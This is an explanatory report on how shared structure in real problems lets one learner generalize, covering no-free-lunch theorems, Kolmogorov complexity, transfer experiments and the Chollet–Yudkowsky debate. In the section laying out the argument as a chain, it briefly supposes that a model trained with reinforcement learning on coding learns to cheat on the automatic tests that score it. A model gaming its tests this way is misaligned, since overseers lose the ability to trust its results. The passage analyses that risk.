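# How shared structure in real-world problems lets one learner generalize across domains

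## What does it mean for one learner to work across domains?

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. For most of its history, the field built a different program for each kind of problem, such as handwriting, translation or chess. Now one system can handle many kinds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls systems that perform a variety of tasks "general-purpose AI", and it describes leading ones that pass licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software, and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do.

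This success seems to conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s, which show that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over every conceivable problem. The usual reply is that the problems people care about are a small and unusual subset. They contain regularities, many of which recur in very different fields, and modern learning methods are biased towards finding them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument.

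### Guessing the next number

Almost everyone continues the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 with 5. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that 29 fits the evidence just as well, because the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the first four places and 29 at the fifth. The formula is t plus the product (t−1)(t−2)(t−3)(t−4), which is zero at each of the first four places. Multiplying that product by a different number can make the fifth term any value, so the first four terms do not determine it.

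In this report, a learner is a procedure that takes in examples and returns a predictor or a policy (a rule for choosing actions). The standard case is a neural network, a large web of simple units with adjustable connection strengths called weights, together with the method that adjusts them. Once training ends and the weights stay fixed, the result is a trained model. When two rules both fit the examples, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it selects.

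A task is a single problem, such as continuing sequences that follow one particular rule, and a task distribution gives the probabilities with which different tasks turn up. In a book of school puzzles, counting and square numbers are common and fourth-degree polynomials are rare, so 5 is a good guess. If the book's author had picked every fifth term by rolling dice, no guess would be better than another. Ortega and colleagues make the dependence explicit by scoring a strategy on its expected loss, where loss measures error:

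expected loss = Σ P(θ) × (average loss on task θ), summed over all tasks θ

Here P(θ) is the task distribution. Until someone specifies it, the phrase "a good learner" has no definite meaning.

Number puzzles are a broader model of learning than they may seem. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) shows how to rewrite other standard problems in the same form. For instance, sorting photographs into cats and dogs becomes predicting the next item in a sequence that alternates photographs with their labels and ends with a new photograph.

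Different learners have different biases, as *What they do when in doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) shows with a small experiment. If 3 maps to 6, then 4 could map to 6 (always say 6), 7 (add three) or 8 (double). To find out which rule each network would learn, Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained several small networks on a single example of this kind, in which a symbol repeated some number of times maps to another symbol repeated twice as often. They then tested inputs up to three symbols shorter or longer, and ran each training 100 times from different random starting points. A convolutional network (which reads its input through a short sliding window) and a transformer (the design behind most current language models) gave the memorised output every time, whatever the input. An LSTM, which reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory, doubled in 94% of runs after an example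 of length 20 but added ten in 95% of runs after an example of length 10.

Nothing in the data favoured any of these rules. The networks had only one layer, so the results are a poor guide to the biases of a large model in 2026. But they show that the bias varies with the network's design and even with the size of the one example.

Bias can also come from earlier training. Ortega and colleagues note that an agent trained in one maze learns the way through that maze, while an agent trained on many mazes learns a strategy for exploring new ones. Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011) had already formalized this idea with a learner that faces an "environment" of related tasks. Under certain restrictions, a set of candidate rules that works on enough of these tasks will also work on new tasks from the same environment, but the theorem gives no assurance about tasks from elsewhere.

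### Simplicity and the length of programs

Most people would defend 5 over 29 by saying that it is simpler. Computer science has an exact version of that thought, which measures simplicity by length of description. Take two strings of forty digits:

0101010101010101010101010101010101010101

1101000111010110001011110010011000101101

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs it. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes this as K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }, where U is the computer, p a program and ℓ(p) its length in bits. If a string is "01" repeated twenty times, a program for it needs only an instruction to print "01" twenty times. If a string looks like a record of coin tosses, there seems to be no shorter program for it than one that contains the whole string. When both strings are extended to a million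 digits, the first program barely grows, since only the repeat count changes, while the second grows to about a million bits.

Switching programming languages changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because a program written in one language will run in another with a fixed-length interpreter in front of it. The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can exceed the length of strings as short as the two above. Those two illustrate the idea, but they are too short for a specific value of K(x) to be meaningful.

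No program can compute K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, for every string x. Suppose a program of a million bits could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order of length and print the first one with complexity above two million bits. That program would be much shorter than two million bits, which contradicts the complexity of the string it prints. In practice, researchers work with upper bounds. Any file compressor provides one, because the compressed file plus the decompression program is at least as long as K. The bound can be very loose. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but an ordinary compressor can't use that structure to shorten them.

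In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned description length into a recipe for prediction. A prior is a set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns before seeing any data, and the Solomonoff prior gives each program of length L bits the weight 2^(−L). That is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for every bit. The probability that the data begin with x is then the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

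M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over programs p whose output starts with x

To predict the next symbol, one divides M of the string with that symbol added by M of the string so far. A program whose output conflicts with the data drops out, and all the others keep a say in proportion to their weight. If the shortest program for plain counting is 20 bits shorter than the shortest one for the polynomial, it gets about a million times the weight, and 5 wins easily without anyone having ruled out 29. (A technical condition, that no complete program is the beginning of another, keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.)

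Hutter reports that these predictions converge rapidly to the right answer on any sequence that a program can generate. This is about as close as theory comes to a universal learner, and Rathmanner and Hutter stress that it assumes only that the environment has some structure, of no particular type. However, the Solomonoff prior, like K, is uncomputable. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes that computable functions can approximate it more and more closely, though in practice it serves as a standard of comparison. Whether real networks have a similar simplicity bias has to be tested experimentally.

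### A general learner is one thing, transfer is another

Saying that an AI method "works across domains" can mean two things. One is that a single learner, called a general learner, succeeds in many domains when it trains on each of them. The other is that a single trained model carries what it learned in one domain into another. This is transfer, a change, good or bad, in performance on one task caused by training on another.

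AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, clearly shows the difference between a general learner and transfer across domains. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started from random play, with no knowledge beyond the rules, and reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours. The same algorithm learned all three games, but it trained a different network for each, with input and output layers that its designers had crafted for that game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero is therefore strong evidence for a general learner, but mild evidence against transfer.

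A later paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), tested an algorithm called DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in 8 domains, including robot control, Atari games and Minecraft. With the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 outperformed methods that specialists had tuned for particular domains. Again, training started afresh for each task. This worked partly because DreamerV3 handles differences in scale carefully. Rewards in one domain can be thousands of times larger than in another, so it passes large quantities through the function sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), which leaves small numbers nearly unchanged and turns 1,000 into about 6.9. Such a technique helps one method work in many domains without carrying any knowledge from Atari to Minecraft, so a learner can be general partly for reasons that have little to do with what its domains have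 in common.

Testing for transfer requires comparing models that trained on other domains with models that did not. *Vintix II* (2026) trained one model on ten domains of control problems and separate models on some of those domains alone, with the same model size, settings and amount of data per domain. On test tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm problems, the ten-domain model outscored the separately trained one by 0.69 to 0.46 in the offline evaluation and 0.14 to zero in the online one. On SinerGym, another of the domains, the two kinds of model scored about the same. These results suggest that transfer occurs, but unevenly across domains. However, the ten-domain model saw more data in total, so any extra data might have helped as much.

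Transfer can also stop abruptly. In *One for All* (2026), models trained on one robot-arm task also handled several others that involve picking, placing or sliding objects, but failed at pressing a button. In the paper's analysis, the tasks that worked together shared a value of one mathematical parameter, while button-pressing needed a very different value. This lends some support to the idea that shared structure governs transfer. However, the paper calls each of these tasks a "domain", where most people would count them all as one, so a claim of cross-domain transfer means little unless we know how different the domains are.

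Language models are the hard case because of how developers train them. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model trains on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights to make each next token (a word or piece of a word) as probable as possible given the ones before it. This is the number puzzle again, on a vast scale. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers; *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the training data as curated pairs of instructions and responses. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely.

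A pretrained model may answer questions about contract law and organic chemistry with the same set of weights. This may reflect transfer, but the pretraining text contained plenty of both subjects, so the model could have learned each from its own material. Testing for transfer would require training a model without the chemistry text and checking whether it did worse at law. Neither evidence for a general learner nor a long list of things that one trained model can do is evidence for transfer. Conversely, transfer between two robot tasks does not show that the same learner would succeed at chess.

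### The argument as a chain

With these terms in hand, the case for shared structure comes down to five claims:

1. Real problems have structure, in the sense that short rules account for much of the data.
2. Different domains share some of that structure.
3. The learners in use today find it.
4. Skill gained in one domain therefore spreads to others.
5. Unwanted behaviour may spread in the same way.

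Each of these conditions can fail even when the ones before it hold. Structure can exist but be useless to any practical learner, as in the digits of π. It can also be learnable but go unused. In Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiment, doubling was a valid rule, but the transformer repeated the one answer it had memorised.

The claim that domains share structure can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that each domain has some short description. That would be enough for a general learner biased towards short rules, even if the rules in different domains were unrelated. The stronger reading is that knowing one domain shortens the description of another. In Hutter's notation, domains x and y share structure in this stronger sense when K(y|x), the length of the shortest program that outputs y given x as input, is well below K(y), the length without that input. Transfer depends on the stronger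 reading, but much of the evidence that real data are compressible bears only on the weaker one.

Even when two domains overlap, a model trained on one may store what it learned in a form that doesn't help in the other. Chess and Go are both two-player, turn-based games of perfect information played on a grid, but AlphaZero's chess network plays Go badly.

The transfer of a skill is even weaker evidence that unwanted behaviour will transfer. Suppose reinforcement learning on programming tasks teaches a model to write better code and also to cheat on the automatic tests that score it. The coding skill might carry over to mathematics while the cheating stays confined to programming, or the cheating might appear in domains where the coding skill is useless. We can't distinguish these cases by measuring skill alone.

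## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a general learner?

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that does well on every possible problem, but not one that does well on every problem people are likely to meet. Much of the argument about the theorems comes from confusing the two.

### An average and a worst case

David Wolpert proved the best-known version for supervised learning in 1996. In supervised learning, the learner sees inputs together with their correct labels. Take a finite set of possible inputs, each with the label 0 or 1, so that a problem is one complete labeling of the set. The learner sees the labels of some inputs and guesses the others, and only the guesses about unseen inputs count. If every labeling is equally probable, then for every learner A:

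average of error(A, f) over all labelings f = 1/2

The proof is that, among the labelings that agree with what the learner has seen, half give any particular unseen input a 0 and half give it a 1, so the seen labels carry no information about the unseen ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) states the result for any number of labels. With k labels, every learner has an error rate of (k − 1)/k, or 90% for ten labels.

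Learners share the same distribution of errors across possible histories, as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts on three successive mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting each morning from the ones before. Every rule makes no errors on one history, one error on three histories, two errors on another three, and three errors on the last, and the rules differ only in which histories these are.

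A textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David gives a version of the theorem that doesn't average over problems. For every learner, there is a problem on which that learner fails and some other learner succeeds. If the training sample covers at most half of the possible inputs, some labeling gives the learner an expected error of at least 1/4 across seen and unseen inputs, while a learner that always outputs that labeling makes no errors. The 1/4 comes from the same averaging argument. At least half the inputs are unseen, and the learner gets half of those wrong on average over all labelings, so at least one labeling must give an error of 1/4 or more. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof.

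Under Wolpert's theorem, all learners tie, but only if every problem has the same weight. The textbook theorem needs no weights, and it does not show that learners tie. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe the philosopher Gordon Belot's results on predicting sequences, where every method has a rival that does well wherever the method does and in some other cases too. Some methods in that setting can therefore be better than others, though none is best. The textbook theorem also does not show how often the problem on which a learner fails will turn up. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure on a problem nobody ever meets does no harm.

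### Three inputs and eight labelings

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a learner sees the labels of the first two of three inputs and guesses the label of the third. The table gives the probability of each of the eight labelings under a uniform distribution and under one that favours constant labelings.

| Labels seen | Possible labelings | Uniform | Tilted towards constants |
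|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000 or 001 | 12.5% each | 40% and 3.3% |
| 0, 1 | 010 or 011 | 12.5% each | 3.3% each |
| 1, 0 | 100 or 101 | 12.5% each | 3.3% each |
| 1, 1 | 110 or 111 | 12.5% each | 3.3% and 40% |

The rule "same again" predicts that the next label will match the last one seen. It is right on 000, 011, 100 and 111, which are four of the eight labelings. Every other rule is also right on four, because each row of the table contains one labeling that ends in 0 and one that ends in 1. Under the uniform distribution, all rules therefore score 50%.

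Under the tilted distribution, the first two labels are equal 86.7% of the time, and all three are equal 80% of the time. When the first two are equal, guessing that the third will match them is therefore right about 92% of the time. When the first two differ, any guess is right half the time. Always repeating the last label therefore has an overall accuracy of 80% plus half of 13.3%, or about 87%. Always guessing the opposite of the last label is right only 13% of the time.

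"Same again" is the same rule in both columns, and only the probabilities differ. Its accuracy, like expected loss, is a sum over problems weighted by their probabilities. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) treats this kind of sum as an inner product of two lists, one for the learner and one for the probabilities. For "same again", the learner's list is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1), with a 1 for every labeling it gets right. Multiplying each entry by the matching probability and adding up gives 50% for the uniform column and 87% for the tilted one. A learner does well when its list has high values for the most probable problems.

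An uneven distribution is therefore not enough for one rule to outperform another. Suppose 000 and 001 had 40% each and the other six labelings shared the rest equally. That distribution is just as far from uniform, but after any two labels the third is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every rule is again right 50% of the time. Lattimore and Hutter mention a general result of this kind, in which all algorithms perform equally well under non-uniform distributions with certain symmetries. The common reply to the theorems, that the real world is not random, is therefore incomplete, because the world also has to be non-random in a way that suits the learner.

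### Why random labels defeat any small classifier

Wolpert's theorem concerns labels the learner has not seen. Goldblum and colleagues prove a version that applies even to the labels in the training data, and it makes the role of compressibility explicit. They score a classifier by its cross-entropy, CE, which is the average of −ln(probability the classifier gave the correct label), so lower is better. A classifier that gives each of C labels equal probability scores ln C, which is the chance level.

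Take n inputs and pick each label uniformly at random from C possibilities. Their Theorem 3.1 says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c)

where K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier in bits and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language. In words, a classifier can beat chance on random labels only by an amount roughly proportional to its own length divided by the number of labels. The bound covers all classifiers at once, including any that a learner picks after studying the labels.

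If a classifier takes a million bits to describe, its cross-entropy on a billion random binary labels can be at most about 0.1% below chance, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 52%. On a million labels, there is no real limit on the accuracy of a classifier of that size, because a program of that length could store every label.

The proof uses the fact that any classifier can serve as a compressor, by giving shorter codes to labels to which it assigns higher probability. The labels then take about n × CE(p)/ln 2 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the classifier. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of k bits or less, but C^n possible labelings, so almost no labeling has a description much shorter than n log₂ C bits. A classifier that beat the bound would provide such a description, so almost no random labeling allows a classifier to beat it.

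Nearly all the problems in the no-free-lunch average are therefore incompressible. At most one binary string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Conversely, if a short classifier predicts a large set of labels well, the labels must have structure, and Goldblum and colleagues use this to measure the compressibility of real datasets. However, compressible labels are not always learnable. A short program can generate the digits of π, for example, but a learner may not be able to predict them from examples.

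### The argument over general intelligence

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", an essay arguing against the idea that an AI able to improve its own design would soon far surpass human intelligence. One of his arguments was that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He said the no-free-lunch theorem establishes this as a fact, because no method beats chance across all possible problems.

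Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but denied that it bears on our world, where a million heads in a row make another head more likely. The reply then sets out a ladder of predictors for a sequence of coin flips, each more general than the last:

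1. A fixed rule gives heads a probability of 0.73 every time. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias, and no amount of evidence will change its forecast for any other coin.
2. Laplace's rule of succession starts with every possible bias equally likely. After M heads and N tails it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads and no tails it still gives tails 1/6. It gets close to 0.73 within a couple of hundred flips of the first coin, and it can learn 0.07 just as readily.
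3. A human can also spot order. On the repeating sequence HTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule learns only that a third of the flips are heads, while a person soon predicts every flip.
4. Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable ideal that weights programs by their length, would eventually pick up any pattern that a short enough program generates.

The lower rungs are simple enough to quantify. Let the loss on a flip be −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome, so a constant 50–50 forecast has a loss of one bit per flip. For 1,000 flips with heads at exactly the stated rate, the total losses in bits are as follows.

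| Sequence | Always 50–50 | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% heads | 1,000 | 841 | 846 |
| 7% heads | 1,000 | 1,789 | 372 |
| 50% heads | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,005 |
| HTT repeated | 1,000 | 1,410 | 924 |

Building in the right bias saves five bits over Laplace's rule, but building in the wrong one can lose more than 1,400. There is still no free lunch, since Laplace's rule does worse than a constant 50–50 prediction on about 99% of all possible sequences of 1,000 flips. But it never does worse by more than five bits, and on a thousand heads in a row it does better by 990. This supports Yudkowsky's remark that generality, if not free, is "not all that expensive".

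So the theorem does not show that general intelligence is impossible, and on that point the reply seems to me plainly right.

Chollet's essay also contains arguments that don't depend on the theorem. Chollet argued that every intelligent system we know is specialised. An octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, because it has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and a moving head. Chollet added that children who grow up without human culture fail to develop human intelligence, so much of what we call intelligence lies outside the brain.

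In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky conceded part of this. Humans are not absolutely general, and they can work on the Moon only because it has a lot in common with the Earth, including the same physics. But specialisation can be rigid or soft. The part of the brain that controls movement might resemble the fixed rule, which always gives heads a probability of 0.73, or a Laplace rule that also begins at 0.73 because it starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. If the coin actually lands heads 7% of the time, the Laplace rule's estimate falls to 0.13 after 1,000 flips and below 0.08 after 10,000. Yudkowsky also objected that needing some experience does not imply needing a great deal of it. AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of self-play.

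How much experience a general learner needs is an empirical question, and Chollet later treats it as one. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) grants that the theorem's uniform distribution does not fit the tasks that matter in our universe. He treats generality as a matter of degree within some scope of tasks, and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill. The definition also accounts for how much new situations differ from old ones.

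Prior knowledge has to be counted because developers can give a system skill without any generality, either by building in the answers or by supplying unlimited training data. In the ladder, the fixed rule slightly outscores Laplace's rule on a coin with 73% heads, but all of its skill was built in from the start. A test based only on scores would therefore rank the less general rule higher. Chollet proposes that test designers state exactly what prior knowledge their tests assume, and suggests a short list of things humans seem to be born knowing about: objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry.

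Chollet also gives evidence that human generality has limits. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. They handle two-dimensional puzzles easily, struggle more in three dimensions, and are effectively helpless in four. These limits are compatible with Yudkowsky's ladder, where a human stands well below the top. Chollet and Yudkowsky still disagree about whether one scale can rank all minds. Chollet thinks any measure needs a human frame of reference, while Yudkowsky ranks predictors by how many of the world's regularities they can learn.

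The theorem came back into the debate in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepted that the theorem constrains any practical, finite system, but accused LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun and three co-authors responded at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems and feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots. They also consider Chollet's description of human intelligence as general "in a limited sense" to be a contradiction in terms.

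That last objection is about a word, but they also make the more substantial argument that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This holds if the system must learn every task separately. But Laplace's rule handles infinitely many coin biases with one formula, because the tasks have a common form. The theorem itself doesn't favour specialists either. In a diagram in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), the area under the performance curve, over all possible distributions, is the same for a general-purpose classifier as for any other. A specialist does better only on its target problems, by a margin that depends on the case. For the coin with 73% heads, the margin was five bits in 846.

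### Hume's problem

Yudkowsky's reply, like every other reply to the theorems, assumes that the world is regular. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what could justify that assumption. Logic can't, because a world whose patterns stop tomorrow involves no contradiction. Experience can't either, because the argument "nature has been regular so far, so it will stay regular" relies on the principle it is meant to support.

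Sterkenburg and Grünwald match the no-free-lunch theorems to the first half of Hume's argument about induction. The theorems show that mathematics alone gives no reason to favour one way of getting from data to predictions over another. Hume's charge of circularity is a philosophical step that the theorems do not include.

Lattimore and Hutter try to do better by changing the weights. They note that under a uniform distribution, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. They replace this distribution with the Solomonoff prior and prove that a free lunch then exists, meaning that some algorithm has an expected error below 1/2 when there are enough inputs and all but a fixed number of the labels are known. The proof works much like the three-input example. The labeling that consists entirely of 1s keeps a fair amount of the weight however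 many inputs there are, so guessing 1 after seeing only 1s lowers the expected error. They call their result "extremely weak" because it does not establish how far below 1/2 the error falls. Even under this prior, they doubt that the best algorithm would do well without well-chosen training examples.

Wolpert replies that this does not refute the theorems, which allow some algorithms to beat others under a prior that favours short programs. Wolpert also describes the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms, not a claim about the world. The algorithms tie again when their performance is averaged over all possible distributions instead of all possible problems. In the three-input example, the distribution that favours 000 and 111 has a mirror image that favours 001 and 110, under which the contrary rule scores 87%.

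Wolpert compares cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing between methods by testing them on data held back from training, with anti-cross-validation, which chooses the method that did worst. Over all possible problems, each beats the other equally often. No scientist would use anti-cross-validation, and Wolpert observes that hardly anyone debates the assumption behind this preference for cross-validation, although nobody has managed to state it formally.

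Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that anyone who says all learners are equal has to justify that claim. A uniform distribution over problems amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned from any number of examples, even though it may look neutral. Averaging over distributions only repeats that assumption one level up. This seems right, but it leaves the question open, since mathematics shows neither that learners are equal nor that they are unequal.

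Sterkenburg and Grünwald give up the search for a single principle behind all induction. Following the philosopher Elliott Sober, they argue that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that different inferences can need different ones. A statistician who fits a standard model to medical data makes an assumption about those data, not about the whole universe. Learning theory can then show that the method does well if the model is sound. Each local assumption still needs support, so Hume's problem becomes a regress instead of a circle, and they admit they have not stopped the regress.

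Hume's problem gives no special reason to doubt general learners, because a program that only plays chess also depends on the future resembling the past. But the local answer suits a general learner less well than it suits the statistician, who picks a new model for each problem. A single network trained on text, images and robot control applies much the same inductive bias to all three, so using it assumes that one bias suits them all.

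A general learner could fail even if every domain were perfectly regular, because the regularities could conflict. Suppose 000 and 111 are common in one domain, and 001 and 110 are common in another. Predicting that the last digit will repeat the one before it is right 87% of the time in the first domain and 13% in the second. Unless the inputs indicate which domain a problem comes from, no rule can average more than 50% across the two. A general learner therefore needs domains whose regularities support the same predictions, or inputs that indicate which regularity applies. Only evidence about real data can show whether either condition holds.

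## What structure do real-world problems share, and why?

An ordinary file compressor can show that real data are not random. Goldblum and colleagues used bzip2 to compress a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the decompression program. After they shuffled the data, the compressed version took 837 megabytes. Shuffling destroys the order of the symbols but leaves their frequencies unchanged, so the whole difference comes from patterns in the order. The gap was smaller for LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, which took 8.36 gigabytes in order and 9.69 shuffled. But bzip2 was not designed for sound, and a better compressor would probably exploit more of the patterns in the recordings.

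### Compressing the labels

A collection of photographs could compress well even if someone had labeled each one by tossing a coin. What matters to a classifier is how briefly one can describe the labels to someone who already has the inputs. As in the proof about random labels, a classifier can serve as a compressor, because the labels it finds probable get shorter codes. The total is:

bits for the labels, given the classifier + bits for the classifier's weights + bits for the program that runs it

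CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Without a classifier, encoding the labels takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. Suppose a classifier reduces this to an average of one bit per label, and its weights take 12,000 bits and its program 20,000. The total is then 82,000 bits, about half as much. At most about one random labeling in 2^80,000 can be compressed that much.

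Even a small network can have hundreds of thousands of weights, which could take more space to store than the labels themselves. To avoid this, Goldblum and colleagues let training move the weights along only 250 to 5,000 random directions, then rounded the result. Their program took about 2.5 kilobytes.

They applied the method to tabular datasets from OpenML, a public repository. They first discarded examples until every class was the same size, so no saving could come from one label being more common. On most of these datasets, the compressed labels were far smaller than the direct encoding. The method also greatly compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Random labels can almost never be compressed this much.

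Each dataset had its own trained network, so the result does not show that any two of them have the same regularity. Suppose the label in one dataset depends on whether the first number exceeds 10, and in another on whether the last two numbers are equal. Both sets of labels compress to almost nothing, but knowing one rule does not shorten the description of the other. A test of shared structure in the stronger sense would send the classifier for one dataset first and check whether the classifier for the other then takes fewer bits. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real datasets share structure. They have some grounds for this, since one network design and one compression recipe worked for many tables, but that evidence mainly supports the weaker reading, in which every dataset has a short description of its own.

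### Why physical data might be simple

A million-pixel greyscale photograph can take 256^1,000,000 forms. An arbitrary rule for recognising cats would need a separate probability for each form, yet networks with a few million weights recognise them well. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, argue that this works because the laws of physics produce only a tiny and unusually simple fraction of all imaginable data.

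They describe data by the function H(x) = −ln p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the data x. Physicists call H the Hamiltonian, or energy. It can usually be written as a sum of a constant, multiples of single variables, multiples of products of two variables, and so on. For a microphone that records air pressure at n successive moments, the table shows how many numbers are needed to specify H as each assumption is added.

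| Assumption added | Numbers needed | For 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| No products of more than two readings | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 501,501 |
| Only neighbouring readings interact | 2n | 2,000 |
| The same rule holds at every moment | 3 | 3 |

The 2,000 numbers are one constant, 1,000 coefficients for the squares of the readings, and 999 for the products of neighbouring readings. Measuring pressure relative to its average removes the linear terms. If the rule is the same at every moment, all the squares share one coefficient and all the products share another, which leaves three numbers.

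Each assumption has some basis in physics. The Hamiltonians that physicists use typically involve products of only two to four variables, partly because a few terms describe small disturbances well and partly because higher-order terms tend to become negligible when one observes only large-scale quantities. Neighbours matter most because things directly affect only what is near them. The third assumption is a symmetry, meaning the same laws apply in different places and at different times.

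Lin and colleagues note that a system's simplicity usually disappears if some of its variables are hidden, or if one observes only a complicated function of them. They claim only that simple Hamiltonians are likelier in practice than a naive prior would suggest. They expect drawings, text and music to be more complex than a simple physical system but still much closer to natural data than to random functions. This is plausible, but they do not test it, which matters because the most general current models train mainly on text.

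They also point out that natural data usually arise in steps. In their simplified example, the choice of "cat" determines a body shape, colour and posture, these determine an image, and further steps add a camera position and a background. Each step is fairly simple, and they prove that a classifier can work backwards through the steps one at a time without losing any more information. A deep network has many layers, so it can handle different steps in different layers. Doing everything in one layer can take far more units. A network with one hidden layer needs more than a million units to multiply 20 numbers together, while a deeper one needs about four for each of the 19 multiplications.

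In the 1960s, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, gave a reason to expect parts within parts well beyond physics. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. One assembles each watch in a single go, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. The other makes stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. If one step in a hundred is interrupted, the first watchmaker needs about 2.3 million steps per watch and the second about 1,200. Complex things that had to develop gradually are therefore likely to have stable parts.

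Simon called such systems "nearly decomposable" because the interactions within each part are much stronger than those between parts. In an office building, the air in each room soon reaches an even temperature, while heat moves slowly between rooms, so one number per room is enough to forecast the building's temperature over a day. This structure lets a learner learn about the parts almost separately. But domains can share it even when their parts do different things. Cells and companies both have parts, for example, but knowing what a mitochondrion does doesn't help a learner understand an accounts department.

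### Functions built from small parts

Computer science has a more general version of the same idea. A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if one can build it from functions that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of these functions grows no faster than a fixed power of d. For example, a knockout tournament finds the largest of 1,024 numbers with 1,023 comparisons, each between two numbers.

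Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this property explains the success of deep networks. To approximate such a function of d inputs with error ε, a network with one hidden layer may need a number of weights proportional to ε^(−d), while a deep network whose connections follow the function's parts needs only about d × ε^(−2). With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, the shallow network may need ten billion weights and the deep one about a thousand, ignoring constant factors. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, prove bounds for learning these functions from examples, and these bounds also avoid the exponential growth. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) likewise names locality and compositionality as the two key principles behind deep learning.

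Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse, because any efficient computation can run on a circuit of simple gates, each with a few inputs. This makes the theory very broad but weakens its explanation of learning. As they acknowledge, a property that every efficiently computable function has cannot distinguish the learnable ones from the rest. A theorem that Oded Goldreich and colleagues published in 1986 shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all efficiently computable functions from examples.

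Some kinds are much easier to learn. In a "staircase" function such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, each term multiplies the previous one by a new variable, so learning one term helps a network learn the next. If only the last term were present, the network would gain less from partial progress. Learning also becomes feasible when the data contain the output of each small part as well as the final answer, as in a textbook's worked solution, provided the parts are learnable. So the way people record their reasoning may matter as much as the structure of the problem.

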